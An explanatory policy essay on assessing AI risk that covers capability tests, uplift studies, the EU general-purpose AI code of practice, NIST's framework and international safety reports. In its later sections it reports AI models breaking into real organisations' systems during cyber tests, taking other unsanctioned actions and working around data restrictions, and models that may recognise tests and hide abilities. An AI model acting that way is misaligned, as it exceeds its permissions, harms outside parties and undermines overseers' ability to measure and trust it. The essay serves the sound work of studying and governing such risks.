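A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In a "capture the flag" test, for example, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Evaluators can repeat these tests on every new model, so they can see an ability growing before anyone uses it to do harm.

A model with a high score may still help a person no more than a search engine would. Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much the model helps. Suppose they give 200 beginners a harmless laboratory task and let half use only the internet, while the other half use the internet and an AI model. If 10 people in the first group and 25 in the second succeed, the model has raised the success rate by an estimated 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 25 points, so even a fairly large study gives only a rough answer. The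 result also applies only to the model tested.

Incident reports describe what models have done outside planned tests. They can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after something has gone wrong.

Thresholds are rules for using this evidence. For example, a company might decide not to release a model without extra safeguards if the model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. Setting the threshold before testing makes it harder for the company to explain away an unwelcome result. The company still has to judge how much ability is dangerous, because tests cannot determine that.

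### The European code, step by step

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) sets out a full procedure based on these kinds of evidence. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. The full text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

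The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the potential of the most advanced models to cause large-scale harm. The AI Act, the EU law behind the code, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do.

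A company that signs the code begins by identifying risks. It must always consider four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
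- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then writes scenarios for each risk it identifies. Loss of control is on the compulsory list, so a company cannot leave it out for being speculative. The British government's public analysis of AI does not discuss loss of control.

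Next, the company analyses the risk. It gathers general evidence, such as past incidents and forecasts, and tests the model. Its testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities at least as skilfully as people who might misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately performing badly. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The company then works out the pathways by which the model could cause the harm, as British departments do when they write a scenario.

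A company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm ("severity" is the code's term for consequence). It can report these as a probability distribution, a range of percentages and losses in euros, or a word such as "moderate". The rule on estimates also sets no assessment period. One company could therefore report a "moderate" risk and another a 1–5% chance of a specified loss, and the regulator could not tell which risk was larger.

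Whether a risk is judged acceptable depends more on thresholds than on these estimates. For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can choose to add risk estimates to these definitions. It must then explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and include a safety margin for testing errors, later improvements and safeguards that fail.

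Suppose a company sets a tier at 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 44%. The company's earlier models gained up to 10 points after release, as users found better ways to use them. Adding a 10-point margin brings the new model to 54%, so the company should treat it as having reached the tier. If the company judges the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

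This is a sensible way to act without a credible probability, because testers can check whether a model has reached a tier. But the company chooses the tiers, and it may choose them badly even if testers can measure them.

Finally, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report, normally due by the time the model goes on the market, must justify the decision to proceed and state what would invalidate that justification. It must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see the model's behaviour as well as its score. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. The company has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess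 or reduce the risk.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines:

| Harm in which the model played a part | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that discovers a breach seven months late can still report it on time, so the deadlines do little good unless somebody is looking for incidents.

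### The code's legal status in late 2026

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. The Commission and a board of national representatives accepted the code on 1 August 2025 as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises that, for companies that sign, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the act, ITPro reports.

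The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, saw this as the end of a very cooperative period.

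A harder test began after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's response that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

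The act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers incidents that happen during tests. Signatories of the code promise to assess models during development as well as at release, so if the exemption covers testing, some of the most informative failures could fall outside the regulator's authority.

### The American framework

The main American framework is less specific. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: "govern", which means assigning responsibility and setting policies; "map", working out where a system will operate and whom it could affect; "measure", testing and tracking the risks; and "manage", deciding what to do about them.

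A hospital buying scheduling software can use the functions in NIST's framework as easily as a company training an advanced model. But the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and does not require it to report the results to a regulator. In 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI, which covers risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but did not propose making the framework compulsory.

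### Reviews of the evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and more than 100 contributors, is the closest thing to a shared scientific assessment of AI risk. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote it controlled the content.

The report separates harms that AI already causes from those that "have not yet materialized", in words quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It describes how strong the evidence is for each risk and where experts disagree, but doesn't assign likelihood bands like those in the British register. Omitting the bands avoids false precision, but a minister cannot use the report to rank an engineered pandemic against a loss of control over AI.

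The statistics in the International AI Safety Report mostly describe abilities and tools. For example, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, and AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, according to a summary by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These figures don't estimate how likely an attack is.

In its December 2025 trends report, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures are useful because the same government body tested successive models, so readers do not have to compare different companies' tests. But they measure performance on tasks the institute chose, under conditions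 it controlled.

Policy researchers have tried to connect such evidence to decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 booklet for policymakers, divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. AI could add to all three in a cyber attack by making the attackers faster, exploiting people's susceptibility to deception, and contributing to failures that spread between connected systems. The federation acknowledges in its longer report that threat and vulnerability are hard to separate if people lose control of an AI system, because a weakness in oversight then creates the threat.

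The booklet suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy which actors they have in mind, what evidence they are relying on, what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. The last question is especially useful for AI, because an official who insists on seeing a disaster before acting will be too late to prevent that disaster.

The federation also wants governments to track a few early-warning indicators, such as how long AI systems can work alone, and to tie them to decisions. The booklet does not specify what level of an indicator should lead to which decision, so officials would still have to set the thresholds.

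### From a test score to a national estimate

Suppose a model completes 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, and a national assessor wants to know the chance that someone will use the model to cause a severe water failure within two years. There are at least five gaps between the test score and that probability.

The first gap is between the test and real use. A test usually has a clear goal and a known solution, while a real network is messy and somebody may be defending it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that performance in tests often fails to carry over to real conditions. Tests can also understate what a model can do, because users may give it better tools than the testers did.

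A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. BISI reports an international finding that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability or behave unusually well, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Risk also depends on which version of a model people can access. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, but most customers get the protected version. The score without safeguards is the relevant one if someone steals the model, users get around the safeguards, or the developer lets anyone download and modify it.

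Assessors need intelligence about hostile groups to estimate how many people want to misuse a model, because tests of the model cannot measure this. They also need to know how potential targets are defended, which varies from one water company to the next.

Invented but plausible guesses show how much these gaps matter. Assume that each group with access makes one attempt:

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
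|---|---|---|
| Score in the test | 60% | 60% |
| True ability, allowing for a model that hid some of it | 60% | 90% |
| Share of that ability that carries over to real networks | 5% | 50% |
| Groups that want to attack a water company | 5 | 50 |
| Share of those groups with access to a version that helps | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that the defences then fail | 5% | 40% |
| Expected successful attacks in two years | 0.00075 | 7.2 |

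Multiplying the figures below the test score gives the expected number of attacks. The chance of at least one success is less than 0.1% with the low guesses, which scores 1 on the British likelihood scale, and above 99% with the high guesses, which scores 5. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the test score alone is compatible with any result on the scale.

The assessor must also subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without AI, so an uplift study can be more useful than a higher-scoring test. Structured expert estimates, like those of Murray and colleagues for cyber attacks, can narrow some of the gaps.

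Test scores are better evidence of changes in risk. If a new model scores 80% on the same test, and access, intentions and defences have not changed, the risk has probably risen.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Incident data can provide some of the evidence about real behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that the tests were a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

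The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what models did, and found three incidents. It had missed some transcripts in which models had internet access, and these included a fourth incident from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

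These incidents show, as a test score would not, that a containment failure by people and harmful behaviour by a model can happen together. An assessor who studied them separately could miss the combination. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security, but also to "motivated reasoning" by the models and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Other developers can look for these specific problems.

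The incidents do not provide a rate that a risk assessment can use. Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test, in which the AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. That is 21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35%. The second rate is more than 20 million times the first, mainly because the two count different kinds of opportunity. Neither is the chance that a released model will take such actions when an ordinary customer uses it.

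The wider search also relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude models, so the reviewer may have shared their blind spots. The search's conclusion covered only incidents of similar or greater severity. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. The disclosures do not cover incidents at companies that have not searched or have not published what they found, so a company that searches thoroughly can look more dangerous than one that does not.

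### Developers as their own assessors

The developer usually runs the tests, chooses the thresholds and writes the report, and it earns money if the model passes. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies make important judgements, such as what "safe" means, which result is conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as judgements. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that regulators can see and compare them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

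The argument for having developers assess their own models is that they hold the evidence, including unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal transcripts, and that an outsider without it would produce a worse assessment. The European code normally requires outside evaluators to test the model too. They must be financially independent of the company and get the same kind of access and time as its own testers. The company may skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become important because few organisations can do this work.

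Outside review has already found problems. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) judged that the February version generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It disagreed most with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's tests for misaligned behaviour were. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers another version, which Anthropic provided in March. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic also found the transcripts containing its fourth cyber incident, which its own search had missed.

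The code also separates duties inside the company. Its drafters recommend that the executive who monitors systemic risk not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these rules with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for companies.

These checks make it harder for a company to misreport its results, but they do less to constrain its choice of thresholds. An outside tester can confirm that a model completes 44% of a set of tasks, but the company, which wants to sell the model, still decides that 50% would be dangerous. The public bears the risk if that figure is too high, so regulators should set thresholds for the four named risks and leave companies free to adopt stricter ones. Regulators would need their own technical staff to do this well. The experts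 who led the drafting recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit alone.
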